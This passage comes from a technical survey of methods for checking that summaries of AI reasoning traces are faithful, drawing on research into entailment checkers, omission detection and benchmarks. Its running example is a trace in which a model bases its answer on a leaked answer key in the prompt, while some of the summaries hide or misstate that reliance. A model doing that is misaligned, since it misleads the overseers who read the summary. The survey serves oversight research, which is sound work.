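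A claim taken out of its sentence may also lose its meaning. "It then rejected this" can't be checked without knowing what "this" refers to. *MiniCheck* tested having GPT-4 rewrite each claim so that it could stand alone. This changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset, but did not improve accuracy. The researchers still consider the step necessary in general, and it is probably needed for reasoning summaries, where "the first reading" or "that price" may refer to something several sentences back.

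### Checkers trained on planted errors

Researchers can train an NLI model to detect unfaithful summaries instead of using an off-the-shelf one. This training requires many examples of unfaithful summaries, and human labels are expensive, so researchers create the examples by introducing errors themselves.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used simple rules to generate training examples for a checker called FactCC. Their program takes a sentence from a news story and labels it consistent, either unchanged or after machine translation into another language and back. To make an inconsistent example, it swaps a name, number or pronoun, or adds or removes a "not", for example changing "Snow was predicted" to "Snow wasn't predicted". FactCC compares one summary sentence at a time with the whole article.

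The same program could turn step 2 of the notebook trace into "A discount on the whole order gives 70.80" and label it inconsistent, which would be a useful example. But it could also copy step 3 unchanged and label it consistent, which would train the checker to pass C. Labeling copied sentences consistent is fairly safe for news stories, because the journalist usually presents each sentence as true, but a model may reject a sentence in its trace soon after writing it.

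Errors made by rule can also be easy to spot from their odd wording. In *Falsesum*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to identify the planted errors from the claim alone, without the article. It was right 82% of the time on FactCC's training data, so a checker could learn much of the task without using the article. Their own method starts from summaries that people wrote. It blanks out parts of a sentence and has a language model fill the gaps with misplaced material from the article or with something invented. For example, it changed "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" to "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". The classifier was right only 69% of the time on these examples. However, when the researchers checked 200 of the false summaries by hand, 14% of those meant to misuse the article and 19% of those meant to invent something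 were actually consistent with it.

The training data for *MiniCheck* is designed for claims such as B, whose support is spread over several sentences. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only in combination, then a document containing both. A second version of the document omits one of the sentences, so the claim loses its support while almost everything else stays the same. Another method deletes sentences from real documents. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from ANLI.

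AlignScore, another checker, relies on a large training set with relatively few planted errors. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) reports that AlignScore's designers converted more than 30 datasets from seven language tasks into 4.7 million training examples, some with machine-made wrong answers. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, keeps the highest chunk score for each summary sentence and averages those scores. It therefore has the same weakness as SummaC when the source supports a claim in one passage and withdraws it in another.

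Wang and colleagues also found that small edits could distort the model's scores. Misspelling "Marie Louise" as "Mari Louze" barely lowered the score, from 0.99 to 0.97, while writing "2,000 ft" as "2000 ft" cut it from 0.98 to 0.02. The second error is worrying for reasoning summaries, which often contain numbers and may have 64.8 in place of 64.80. The researchers trained a replacement on about a tenth of the data, which they cleaned and supplemented with examples of altered names and numbers. The new model gave scores of 0.44 for the misspelt name and 0.86 for the number without its comma.

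### LLM judges, and what still counts as unsupervised

An LLM judge can do the same job from a prompt that contains the source and one claim and asks whether the source supports the claim. *MiniCheck* tested eight language models this way in 2024, without giving them sample judgements. GPT-4 was the most accurate, but checking about 13,000 claims with it cost $107, while the paper's best small checker was almost as accurate and cost $0.24. Even a short text can require many checks. *MiniCheck* cites an earlier project in which biographies of 110 to 150 words contained 26 to 41 separate facts. Checking each fact against five documents took 130 to 205 checks per biography.

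All of these methods can score a reasoning summary unsupervised, in the restricted sense that none of them learned from labelled pairs of traces and summaries. Only some of them are also unsupervised for news summaries. The classifier in *TRUE*, the basic version of SummaC and INFUSE use labels from general NLI data, and an LLM judge without sample judgements needs no labels in its prompt. FactCC, Falsesum, MiniCheck and the learned version of SummaC all trained on pairs labelled as consistent or inconsistent, though a program or a language model produced most of the labels. Kryściński and colleagues call this weak supervision. AlignScore's training data also included summarisation data. If a developer planted errors in summaries of traces and trained a checker on them, that checker would not be unsupervised for reasoning either.

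### From a score to a verdict

Passing or failing a summary requires a threshold, and choosing one can require labelled data. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, using summaries that people had already labelled. The same method would not work for reasoning summaries without labelled traces. *MiniCheck* instead fixes the threshold at the midpoint of the scale, usually 0.5, and reports that small changes have little effect because most checkers give scores close to the ends of the range. This supports a fixed threshold for single claims, but less so for averages over several sentences, which often fall near the middle. For example, the three-sentence summary that scored 0.67 passes at 0.5 but fails at 0.7.

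Averaging also hides isolated errors. If a summary has five sentences that score 0.97 and one that scores 0.01, its average is 0.81, and a single false sentence lowers the average even less in a longer summary. *TRUE* suggests taking the minimum instead, though this rejects more good texts. If a checker wrongly failed 5% of supported sentences, independently of one another, it would reject about 40% of faithful ten-sentence summaries. In the tests by Laban and colleagues, replacing the average with the minimum lowered balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 68.8%. For reasoning summaries the minimum may still be the better choice, since one false sentence about why the model chose its answer can completely mislead a reader. It would make sense to show the reader the lowest-scoring sentence along with the score, so that they can overrule a false alarm.

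The last choice is whether "neutral" counts as a failure. *MiniCheck* and Utama and colleagues merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label. A score that uses only the entailment probability has much the same effect, since either outcome lowers it. If a summary failed only when the trace contradicted it, summary E, "It trusts answer keys over its own reasoning", would probably pass, because the trace neither supports nor rules out such a habit. For reasoning summaries, "neutral" therefore has to count as a failure. But the merged label gives E the same verdict as D, which the trace contradicts, so a developer trying to fix the summariser would want to keep the two labels separate.

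## How omission and loss of detail are measured

A summariser of hotel reviews can do well on any forward test by writing that most guests found the rooms clean, because some review will nearly always support that. But a traveller comparing hotels learns almost nothing from such a summary. Bhaskar, Fabbri and Durrett (2022) realised in *Prompted Opinion Summarization with GPT-3.5* that such statements could inflate their entailment score, so they added a second score, genericity, which measures how little a summary says about its particular subject.

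### Sentences that would fit another text

Under their definition, a claim is generic if statements in other summaries also entail it. Bhaskar and colleagues have GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, split each summary into short claims. Let Z and Z′ be the claims in two summaries that the same system wrote about different hotels. For every claim in Z, the basic version of SummaC scores how strongly each claim in Z′ entails it, from −1 for contradiction to 1 for entailment, and the method keeps the highest score. The average of these top scores is sim(Z, Z′). Averaging again over all N pairs of summaries gives the genericity of the system:

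G = (1/N) Σ sim(Z, Z′)

A variant replaces the average top score with the share of claims whose top score is above a threshold of 0.5.

Bhaskar and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, the average rarity of a summary's words. Rarity is usually measured by inverse document frequency (IDF), which is log(D/d) for a word that occurs in d of a collection's D texts. In a collection of 1,000 sentences about shopping, "discount" might occur in 400 and "notebook" in 2, giving them IDFs of 0.9 and 6.2. Bhaskar and colleagues treated each sentence of all the summaries as a text and left out function words such as "the". A low average means that a summary uses common words.

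The results for hotel reviews were as follows, from least to most generic.

| System | Genericity | Claims above 0.5 | Average IDF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QFSumm, which copies sentences from the reviews | 0.640 | 64.6% | 12.00 |
| GPT-3.5, after sorting by topic and extracting key sentences | 0.738 | 73.7% | 7.82 |
| GPT-3.5, after extracting key sentences | 0.759 | 76.5% | 6.93 |
| GPT-3.5, sorting by topic and summarising in rounds | 0.781 | 80.1% | 8.40 |
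| GPT-3.5, sorting by guests' ratings and summarising in rounds | 0.788 | 80.0% | 8.87 |
| AceSum, an earlier review summariser | 0.828 | 82.8% | 5.77 |

AceSum was the most generic system but had the best forward score. Its claims had an average top score of 92.5 out of 100 against the reviews, slightly above the 91.6 of QFSumm, which only copies from the reviews. So vague summaries can pass in practice, as the definition of entailment implies. The two GPT-3.5 systems that summarised in rounds were more generic than the two that extracted sentences first. Bhaskar and colleagues think this is because each round has to reconcile differing opinions. Summarising a long trace in chunks, and then summarising the summaries, might lose detail in a similar way.

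A low genericity score can result from invented details, because they are specific too. On Amazon product reviews, a system called FewSum was less generic than any of the GPT-3.5 systems, but 77% of its claims had no support in the reviews. Genericity is therefore useful only alongside a forward test.

The two measures of vagueness agree about the systems at either end of the table but put the four in the middle in almost opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.8. Bhaskar and colleagues write that extracting sentences first helps on both measures, but their figures show that this step made the wording more common. A summary can make an unusual claim in common words, such as "It copied the answer", or a trivial one in rare words. Word rarity also can't separate a right figure from a wrong one, since 70.80 is as unusual as 64.80. Bhaskar and colleagues compared their other entailment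 scores with their own ratings of the summaries but did not do this for genericity, so it is unclear which of the two measures is closer to what a reader would call vague.

### Genericity for a reasoning summary

The formula scores a system, but it can also score a single summary if Z stays fixed and only Z′ varies. Summary B of the notebook trace, "It computed the total and applied the discount", would fit almost any shopping problem. Suppose the other summaries are about a group discount on cinema tickets, a student discount on a train fare and a grocery voucher. B's claim about the total might score 0.9 against all three, and its claim about the discount might score 0.9 against the first two and 0.3 against the voucher. B's average scores against the three summaries are then 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, so its genericity is 0.8, and five of the six top scores are above the threshold. Summary F, "It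 found 72, then 64.80 with the discount on the whole order", would score close to zero, because no other summary is likely to entail those two figures.

These results depend on a pool of comparable summaries. Among summaries of medical reasoning, B would look distinctive. The opposite problem is more serious. If a model often finds leaked answers in its prompts, many summaries in the pool will mention an answer key, and "It used an answer key from the prompt" will count as generic, even though a reader of the notebook summary needs that sentence most. Genericity measures how well a sentence distinguishes one trace from others, whereas specificity is about how much the sentence rules out. The two usually go together, but a sentence that reports a common fault can be specific and still count as generic.

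Computing the score requires many summaries to compare, which a developer has but a user who sees only one summary does not.

### Testing the summary against each step

F passes both a forward test and a genericity test, since it is accurate and specific. To find out what it leaves out, one has to start from the trace. Coverage does this by running entailment in reverse, one step at a time:

1. Split the trace into M steps.
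2. Take the whole summary as the premise and the first step as the hypothesis, and run the classifier.
3. If the entailment score is above a threshold, count the step as covered.
4. Repeat for every step, then divide the number of covered steps by M.

If cᵢ is 1 when the summary covers step i and 0 when it doesn't, then

coverage = (1/M) Σ cᵢ

Using the summary as the premise and each step of the trace as a hypothesis avoids one difficulty of the forward test, because the summary is short enough for an ordinary NLI model. A trace of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 runs of the classifier, however many sentences the summary has.

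Notebook summary A briefly gives all six steps, while summary C reads "It applied the discount to the four notebooks beyond 20, giving 70.80".

| Step | A | B | C | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. 24 × 3 = 72 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 2. Discount on the whole order gives 64.80 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3. Discount beyond 20 gives 70.80 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4. The wording does not settle it | yes | no | no | no |
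| 5. The key has 64.80 | yes | no | no | no |
| 6. Take the first reading, answer 64.80 | yes | no | no | no |
| Coverage | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

In the table, a step counts as covered if the summary gives its result. Under strict entailment, even A could lose a step. Under a looser rule that didn't require the numbers, B would cover step 1 and at least one of the two discounts, which would put it level with F. B's score depends almost entirely on how much detail the measure's designer requires for each step.

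C scores higher than B on coverage because it reproduces step 3 correctly, even though it misreports the answer. Coverage counts what a summary gets right and does not subtract for errors. F's two figures are exact, but it omits the note with the answer key, which determined the answer.

### Why full coverage is the wrong target

Coverage also falls when a summary rightly leaves things out. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026), a workshop paper, illustrates what can happen when a measure treats every missing fact as a fault. Adeola trained an embedding model, which assigns similar lists of numbers to similar texts, to respond to facts more than to wording. Each of the 66,610 training examples contains an original text, a longer rewrite that keeps all the facts, and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium". The model rated the altered copy as closer to the original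 than the faithful rewrite in 99.6% of the test cases before training and in about 70% after.

Adeola then applied the model to 1,600 summaries of news articles that experts had rated. The correlation between the experts' consistency ratings and the similarity of source and summary fell from 0.21 before training to 0.02 after it. Adeola attributes the drop to omission, because the training rewards two texts for containing the same facts, whereas a faithful summary contains only some of the facts in its source.

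Omission is a plausible explanation, but it may not be the only one. The correlation with fluency, which has no obvious connection with missing facts, also fell, from 0.12 to 0.01. Training had pushed most scores into a narrow band. On the photo-caption pairs of Bowman and colleagues, the gap in average similarity between entailed and contradictory pairs shrank from 0.22 to 0.08. The model may have become worse at telling texts apart outside the task it was trained for.

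Good human-written summaries also have low coverage. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) compared hospital notes with the summaries doctors wrote from them. Only 5.9% of the sentences in the notes appeared directly in the summary, and another 30.5% were related to something in it. By the strict formula, a typical doctor's summary would cover about 6% of the record, and a poor summary might get the same score by covering a different 6%.

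The usual remedy is to give each step a weight wᵢ for how much it matters:

weighted coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose step 5 of the notebook trace has a weight of 5 and the other five steps each have a weight of 1, for a total of 10. A summary that omits only step 1 then scores 0.9, while one that omits only step 5 scores 0.5. Without weights, both would score 5 out of 6. Adding the weights also lowers F from 0.33 to 0.2. But these weights come from someone who already knows that the note is important, and an automatic measure needs another source for them.

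### Letting a human summary decide what matters

One solution is to count as important whatever a person included in a summary of the same text. *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2022) does this for chats, emails, meetings and customer-service conversations. It defines an omission as content in the human summary that is missing from the machine's. A program uses word overlap to find the lines of dialogue that each summary draws on, and labels a line as omitted if only the human summary draws on it. The program also compares the two summaries word by word, so it can detect lost detail as well as missing content. In one conversation, for example, Karen says she will ask a friend who is a psychologist for advice. The machine summary mentions only "her friend", so the program flags that line. Three annotators checked 1,000 sets of labels and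 accepted about 95% of them.

By this standard, at least 70% of the summaries from pretrained models had an omission, and the figure was close to 90% for meetings and for customer-service exchanges on Twitter. These models are much older than today's, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

Zou and colleagues also trained classifiers to find the omitted lines without the human summary, which anyone checking a new text would also lack. The classifiers did poorly, with the best F1 scores between 41% and 51%, depending on the type of conversation. (F1 combines the share of flagged lines that were real omissions with the share of real omissions that the classifier flagged.) Omissions were harder to find in better summaries. On everyday chats, the best classifier scored 56% for summaries from a weak model but only 38% for those from BART-large, one of the strongest models tested. The better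 summaries already included the obvious points, and the points they omitted were harder to recognise as important.

### OmitEHR, and importance learned from past summaries

OmitEHR, the system that Lin and colleagues built, needs no human summary of the text it is checking because it learns from summaries that doctors have already written. Hospitals have a practical reason to check for omissions. Lin and colleagues cite an evaluation in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements in 147 machine-written chart summaries.

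OmitEHR measures the salience of each sentence in a patient's notes (whether it belongs in the summary) and its coverage (whether it is there). For salience, the researchers used GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to label 2.9 million sentences from 5,000 hospital admissions as absent from the doctor's summary (0), indirectly related to it (1) or directly included (2). They then trained a small language model to predict, from the notes alone, the probability that a sentence would get a 1 or a 2.

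To check a new summary, OmitEHR selects the 100 sentences with the highest predicted salience, and an LLM judge labels each one's coverage on the same scale. Sentences labeled 0 become candidate omissions. The judge is the expensive part, but it labels at most 100 sentences however long the record is. A check took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents.

On 750 admissions that were not in the training data, the salience model had an AUC of 0.828, meaning it ranked a sentence that belonged in the summary above one that didn't about 83% of the time. GPT-5-mini reached 0.806 when prompted to estimate salience. A classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 0.767, so a sentence's vocabulary reflects much of what makes it salient in medical notes. Sentence length alone reached 0.593, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

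Two board-certified clinicians then reviewed candidate omissions from 25 machine-written summaries, without knowing which system had flagged each one. For each summary, they saw the ten highest-ranked candidates from OmitEHR and the ten highest-ranked from a system that used GPT-5-mini for salience.

| Candidates confirmed as meaningful omissions | OmitEHR | LLM for salience |
| --- | --- | --- |
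| By at least one clinician | 141 of 250 (56%) | 83 of 250 (33%) |
| By both clinicians | 71 of 250 (28%) | 17 of 250 (7%) |

OmitEHR was clearly better, but the clinicians agreed on only about half of the omissions that either of them confirmed, which suggests that experts differ on what a summary needs. The study measured how many of the flagged sentences were real omissions, but not how many real omissions the system missed. It probably missed quite a few, because OmitEHR checks only 100 sentences and an average record had more than 200 that GPT-5-mini had labelled as salient. None of the candidates were decoys, so it is unknown how often the clinicians would have confirmed a sentence that didn't matter.

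On the notebook trace, OmitEHR would not flag B's vagueness about the total and the discount. Step 1 supports B's claim about the total and adds a figure, so it gets a 1 on OmitEHR's scale and counts as covered. The discount is scored the same way. OmitEHR would flag steps 4 and 5 if the salience model ranked them highly. For F, it would flag those two steps and probably step 3.

The salience model's ranking of step 5 would depend on the summaries it was trained on. Doctors have been summarising hospital stays for the next doctor for decades, but there is no comparable archive of summaries written to judge whether a model's reasoning was trustworthy. A developer could train on summaries by a language model instead, but if those tended to leave out leaked answers, the salience model would learn to rank leaked answers low. Having auditors summarise a few hundred traces would probably be better,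 though the method could then no longer be called unsupervised.

MED-OMIT, an earlier method that Lin and colleagues describe, weights each missing fact by its effect on a simulated diagnosis. A similar method for reasoning would weight each step by its causal effect on the answer. Measuring that effect requires experiments on the model.

### When leaving out detail broadens a claim

In a medical abstract, leaving out the patients, the dose or the length of the trial can turn a result about one group into a claim about everyone. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often language models do this. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, most of them summaries of 200 abstracts from leading journals and the rest of 100 full medical articles. They looked for three features in the conclusions of each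 original and each summary:

| Feature | Original | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic: about a whole category, with no "many" or "75%" | Disinformation had strong effects on participants' beliefs | Disinformation undermines individuals' beliefs |
| Present tense | Coffee did not result in more premature heartbeats | Coffee does not increase them |
| Action-guiding | The results support the use of the Mediterranean diet | The diet should be considered |

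(The examples are shortened.) A text with any of these features counted as generalised. Two experts coded all the texts, and a third person coded 100 of them without knowing who or what had written them. Agreement was good (Peters and Chin-Yee report kappas from 0.79 to 0.95).

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised most, in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. These are net figures for 100 medical abstracts, calculated by subtracting the number of originals with a generalised conclusion from the number of summaries with one. With one prompt, 93 of LLaMA's summaries had such a conclusion, as did 20 of the originals, so its net figure was 73 out of a possible 80. Claude models ranged from −1% to 20%. The three worst models had their highest figures with a prompt that told them not to introduce inaccuracies, and across all the models this prompt nearly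 doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. When several models summarised full articles, the odds were almost five times as high as for summaries that experts had written for a medical digest.

Not all of these cases are errors. Peters and Chin-Yee assessed whether summaries made broader claims than the original, not whether those claims were justified, and readers may see "is associated" as the normal way to report "was associated". In the detailed breakdown for four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries always equals the number that moved from past to present tense, probably because generics are in the present tense by definition.

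Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025, and no direct replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Generics in science communication*, a related survey from 2026, found that language models rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, more highly than laypeople and experts did. It suggests that models may overuse generics because they give such claims too much credence. This explanation would fit Peters and Chin-Yee's result but doesn't confirm it.

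### Would an NLI model notice?

Peters and Chin-Yee relied on human coders, so their study doesn't show whether an entailment measure would have caught the same shifts. By strict logic it should, because a result in one trial does not entail a general claim. But NLI models are trained on people's labels, and the usual labeling guidelines accept inferences that are only very likely. A reader who learns that coffee did not cause extra heartbeats in a trial may well infer that it does not cause them in general, so labeling the pair as entailment would be consistent with a classifier's training.

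Training on photo captions is unlikely to help a model distinguish "was" from "is". Both sentences in a pair describe the same moment, so annotators rarely had a reason to make that distinction. Changing the tense also leaves nearly all the words the same, which tends to keep the entailment score high.

Generics are difficult because their scope is ambiguous. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that "children like sweets" can refer to some, most or all children. A claim about some children might follow from a study of fifty, but a claim about all children certainly doesn't, so even careful annotators could disagree about the label. Recommendations are probably the easiest of the three shifts to detect, because words like "should" often have no counterpart in the source.

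In reasoning summaries, the shift from past to present tense separates "It relied on an answer key" from summary E, "It trusts answer keys over its own reasoning". Genericity and coverage don't help much with E. Few other summaries would entail it, so it looks specific, and its low coverage doesn't prove it false. That leaves the forward test, and a developer can check in advance whether a given classifier can tell the two kinds of claim apart. They could write a few hundred true summary sentences in the past tense, turn each into a statement about the model's habits, and score both versions against the same trace. If the scores hardly differ, the classifier can't be relied on to catch claims like E.

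A simpler safeguard may be enough in many cases. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers make their systems summarise scientific results in the past tense. A reasoning trace records something that happened once, so a summariser could report all of it in the past tense, and a short program could flag any verb in the present. This check would flag E but miss "It always trusted answer keys", which is in the past tense. It would also be useless with a summariser that narrates in the present tense, as in "The model computes the total".

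## How the scores compare with human judgements of document summaries

Researchers test a checker by asking people whether a source supports its summary, then comparing the checker's scores with those answers. Early tests used news stories, and later ones added chatbot replies, meetings and long reports. These sources are all documents, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well checkers work on summaries of reasoning.

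### Three statistics and one example

Suppose several people rate how consistent five summaries are with their sources, on a scale of 1 to 5, and a summary counts as faithful if its average rating is above 4. A checker scores the same five summaries.

| Summary | Average human rating | Label | Checker's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V | 5.0 | faithful | 0.9 |
| W | 4.7 | faithful | 0.8 |
| X | 4.3 | faithful | 0.4 |
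| Y | 2.0 | unfaithful | 0.6 |
| Z | 1.0 | unfaithful | 0.1 |

There are six pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful summary. The checker scores the faithful summary higher in all but one pair (X and Y), so its AUC (also called ROC AUC) is 5/6, or 0.83. This figure doesn't depend on a pass mark.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries passed and the share of unfaithful ones caught, so it depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.5, the checker passes two of the three faithful summaries and catches one of the two unfaithful ones, which gives 58%. With a pass mark of 0.7, it would still pass two faithful summaries but catch both unfaithful ones, which would give 83%.

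Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a summary's two ranks and n is the number of summaries. The checker's order differs from the human one only in swapping X and Y, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If the checker had swapped V and W instead, the correlation would still be 0.9, but the AUC would be 1 because V and W are both faithful. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't show whether the checker ranks every faithful summary above every unfaithful one.

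### News and chatbots, 2019 to 2022

In a fairly easy test by Falke and colleagues (2019), the checker reads a news text and two summary sentences on the same point, then picks the sentence that is consistent with the text. The test has 373 items, and guessing would be right half the time. According to the results that Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) list in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, an NLI model chose the official answer 78.3% of the time, FactCC 70.0% and people 83.9%.

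Maynez and colleagues (2020) had three annotators check each of 2,500 one-sentence news summaries for hallucinations, meaning content that the article doesn't support. At least two annotators found a hallucination in about 90% of the summaries. Laban and colleagues combined these labels with five other sets in the SummaC benchmark. Averaged over the six sets, balanced accuracy was 56.8% for a simple check for names that don't occur in the article, 72.1% for the basic version of the SummaC method, and 74.4% for the learned version. But on the one-sentence summaries, the name check scored higher than the basic version, at 63.3% compared with 58.4%.

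*TRUE* has the fullest comparison of entailment with overlap. The table gives AUCs for *TRUE*'s large NLI model, basic SummaC and two measures of similarity to the source, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. BERTScore compares words by numerical representations of their meaning, so near-synonyms also count.

| Texts | What annotators did | NLI | SummaC | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
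| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRANK: news summaries | Marked types of factual error, sentence by sentence | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| SummEval: news summaries | Rated consistency from 1 to 5 | 0.805 | 0.817 | 0.772 | 0.688 |
| QAGS: news summaries | Judged whether each sentence was consistent | 0.821 | 0.809 | 0.691 | 0.671 |
| QAGS: one-sentence news summaries | The same | 0.838 | 0.781 | 0.495 | 0.529 |
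| Maynez and colleagues: one-sentence news summaries | Looked for hallucinations | 0.779 | 0.713 | 0.628 | 0.475 |
| BEGIN: chatbot replies based on Wikipedia | Chose entailment, contradiction or one of three kinds of neutral | 0.826 | 0.820 | 0.879 | 0.864 |
| Average of nine sets, including these | | 0.815 | 0.814 | 0.714 | 0.692 |

Entailment measures score about ten points higher than the others on average. On one-sentence summaries, ROUGE-L does no better than chance, because faithful and unfaithful summaries share almost equally few words with the article. The exception is BEGIN, where word overlap separates faithful replies from unfaithful ones well, with average ROUGE-L scores against the source of 0.465 and 0.159. The BERTScore result needs a caveat, because *TRUE* ran it on a language model that had been trained on NLI data.

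The best measures made different mistakes. Averaging the scores of three measures raised the AUC from 0.815 to 0.860. The three were the NLI model, SummaC and a method that generates questions from the summary and answers them from the source.

### Meetings, papers and reports

AggreFact (2023) pooled nine sets of labels for news summaries, and Zhang and colleagues used them to test INFUSE, which builds a separate premise for each summary sentence. INFUSE had an AUC of 0.73 on one-sentence summaries and 0.76 on longer ones. Zhang and colleagues also collected 563 labelled summaries of other kinds of text. For meetings and for groups of news articles, a summary counted as faithful only if it had the top consistency rating of 5. For the other three kinds, a majority of annotators had to call it consistent.

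| Source | INFUSE | Basic SummaC | Whole document as premise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government reports | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Scientific papers | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Chemistry papers | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Several news articles | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Meeting transcripts | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.37 |

On the last three kinds, the scores give almost no indication of which summaries people trusted. Each kind has only about a hundred summaries, so small differences between methods mean little, and even the 0.37 may be partly bad luck. The result on meetings is still a warning for anyone who wants to check summaries of reasoning, because meetings are probably the most like a reasoning trace of the five kinds. People in meetings make suggestions, drop them and change their minds. Zhang and colleagues blame vocabulary and genre for the poor results on meetings and chemistry, and repetition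 between articles for those on grouped news. Their main results don't include ROUGE or BERTScore, so it is unclear whether overlap measures would have done better.

### LLM judges

Luo and colleagues tested ChatGPT on the SummaC benchmark in 2023. When they asked it to explain its reasoning, its balanced accuracy averaged 74.0%, about the same as the learned version of SummaC. On five of the six sets it accepted more than 95% of the consistent summaries, but it also accepted far too many of the inconsistent ones. On Polytope, where 93% of the summaries are inconsistent, its balanced accuracy was 61.4%, which means it caught fewer than 28% of the inconsistent summaries.

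ChatGPT judged summaries better when it could compare two versions. It accepted a summary that left out the words "half of" and so attributed all of a rental company's income to welfare recipients. When it saw a correct version next to the faulty one, it chose the correct one and explained why. On the 373 items from Falke and colleagues, it picked the right sentence 85.2% of the time.

ChatGPT's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with human ratings on FRANK, compared with 0.30 for FactCC. But FRANK combines two collections of news summaries, and within them ChatGPT's correlation was only 0.46 and 0.27. The combined figure is probably higher because one collection has many more errors than the other, so giving its summaries lower ratings on average raises the correlation.

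Most current results are for LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark released with *MiniCheck* in 2024. It now has 29,320 claims from eleven datasets, and its leaderboard shows the average balanced accuracy across them. In October 2025, *HalluGuard* reported 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model not specially trained for this task. By November 2026, specialised models held the top places. Their developers call them decision models because they answer a question with a probability instead of text. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, list 79.5% for the best of them, which has 27 billion parameters, and 77.8% for a version a third of that size.

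Hobbs and Hinson also tested a system of their own, which combines two decision models with a general-purpose frontier model. On a sample of 2,992 claims, they compared it with its parts:

| Checker | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First decision model | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Second decision model | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
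| Frontier model as judge | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The scores of the frontier model and the combined system are too close to rank. Hobbs and Hinson own the company that sells the combined system. They don't name the models in it, so outsiders can't rerun the test, but they did release the verdict on every claim, so others can check the arithmetic. Two checkers with almost the same balanced accuracy can behave quite differently. The first decision model accepts about a third of the unsupported claims, while the frontier model accepts a fifth but rejects twice as many supported ones.

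Progress on this benchmark has been slow. GPT-4 averaged 75.3% in the 2024 tests, which covered about 13,000 claims. Today's benchmark is the same size without RAGTruth, which was apparently added later. On the other ten datasets, the best decision model averages about 78%, a gain of roughly three points in two and a half years.

### Rare errors

One of the eleven sets, AggreFact-CNN, consists of 558 news summaries of several sentences each, of which only 57 are labelled unfaithful. The first decision model passed 97% of the faithful summaries and caught 21 of the unfaithful ones, so its plain accuracy is 91% even though it missed 36 of the 57. Its balanced accuracy of 67% reflects these misses, but they are hard to see in its leaderboard-style average of 77.9%. The combined system caught 33 of the unfaithful summaries. It was right about 15 summaries that the first decision model got wrong.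 Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents read these cases, without a human check, and report that eight of the 15 depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. A checker that reads a summary as a whole seems to have difficulty when a mostly accurate summary contains a single wrong detail, and a reasoning summary that misstates only the reason for the answer would be an example.

Alarms are also less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 reasoning summaries, of which 100 are unfaithful, and the frontier model's rates in the table still hold. The model would catch about 80 of the 100 unfaithful summaries, but it would also reject 20.3% of the 9,900 faithful ones, or about 2,010. Only about one alarm in 26 would be correct, and a reviewer might soon stop reading them.

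A checker can also favour one style of writing over another. The combined system passed 95% of the faithful summaries in AggreFact-CNN but only 65% of those in AggreFact-XSum, whose one-sentence summaries paraphrase heavily. A developer who used it to choose between two equally faithful summarisers might therefore pick the one that copies more. This fits a broader finding in *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) that automatic measures inconsistently misestimate the factual accuracy of whole systems. Errors that vary between systems can change their ranking, which a uniform error would not do.

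### How good are the labels?

Godbole and Jia assumed that the labels in LLM-AggreFact were accurate, but others have found many that aren't. *TRUE* reports wrong labels in 35 of 80 examples that its three best measures had all got wrong, and in ten of 100 examples chosen at random. At the error rate in the random sample, a perfect checker would appear to be right only 90% of the time.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, took 1,749 claims from the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact and three other datasets. They had four language models check each claim and looked for cases where a model disagreed with the label but gave reasons that three LLM judges accepted. This left 344 claims for the researchers to examine. The model was wrong in 68 of these and the label was wrong in 117. The other 159 were ambiguous, for example because the source had "1000.3" where the claim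 had "1000".

Correcting the labels changed the ranking of the checkers. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims.

| Checker | Original labels | Corrected, without ambiguous claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| o1, an OpenAI reasoning model | 72.7 | 85.4 |

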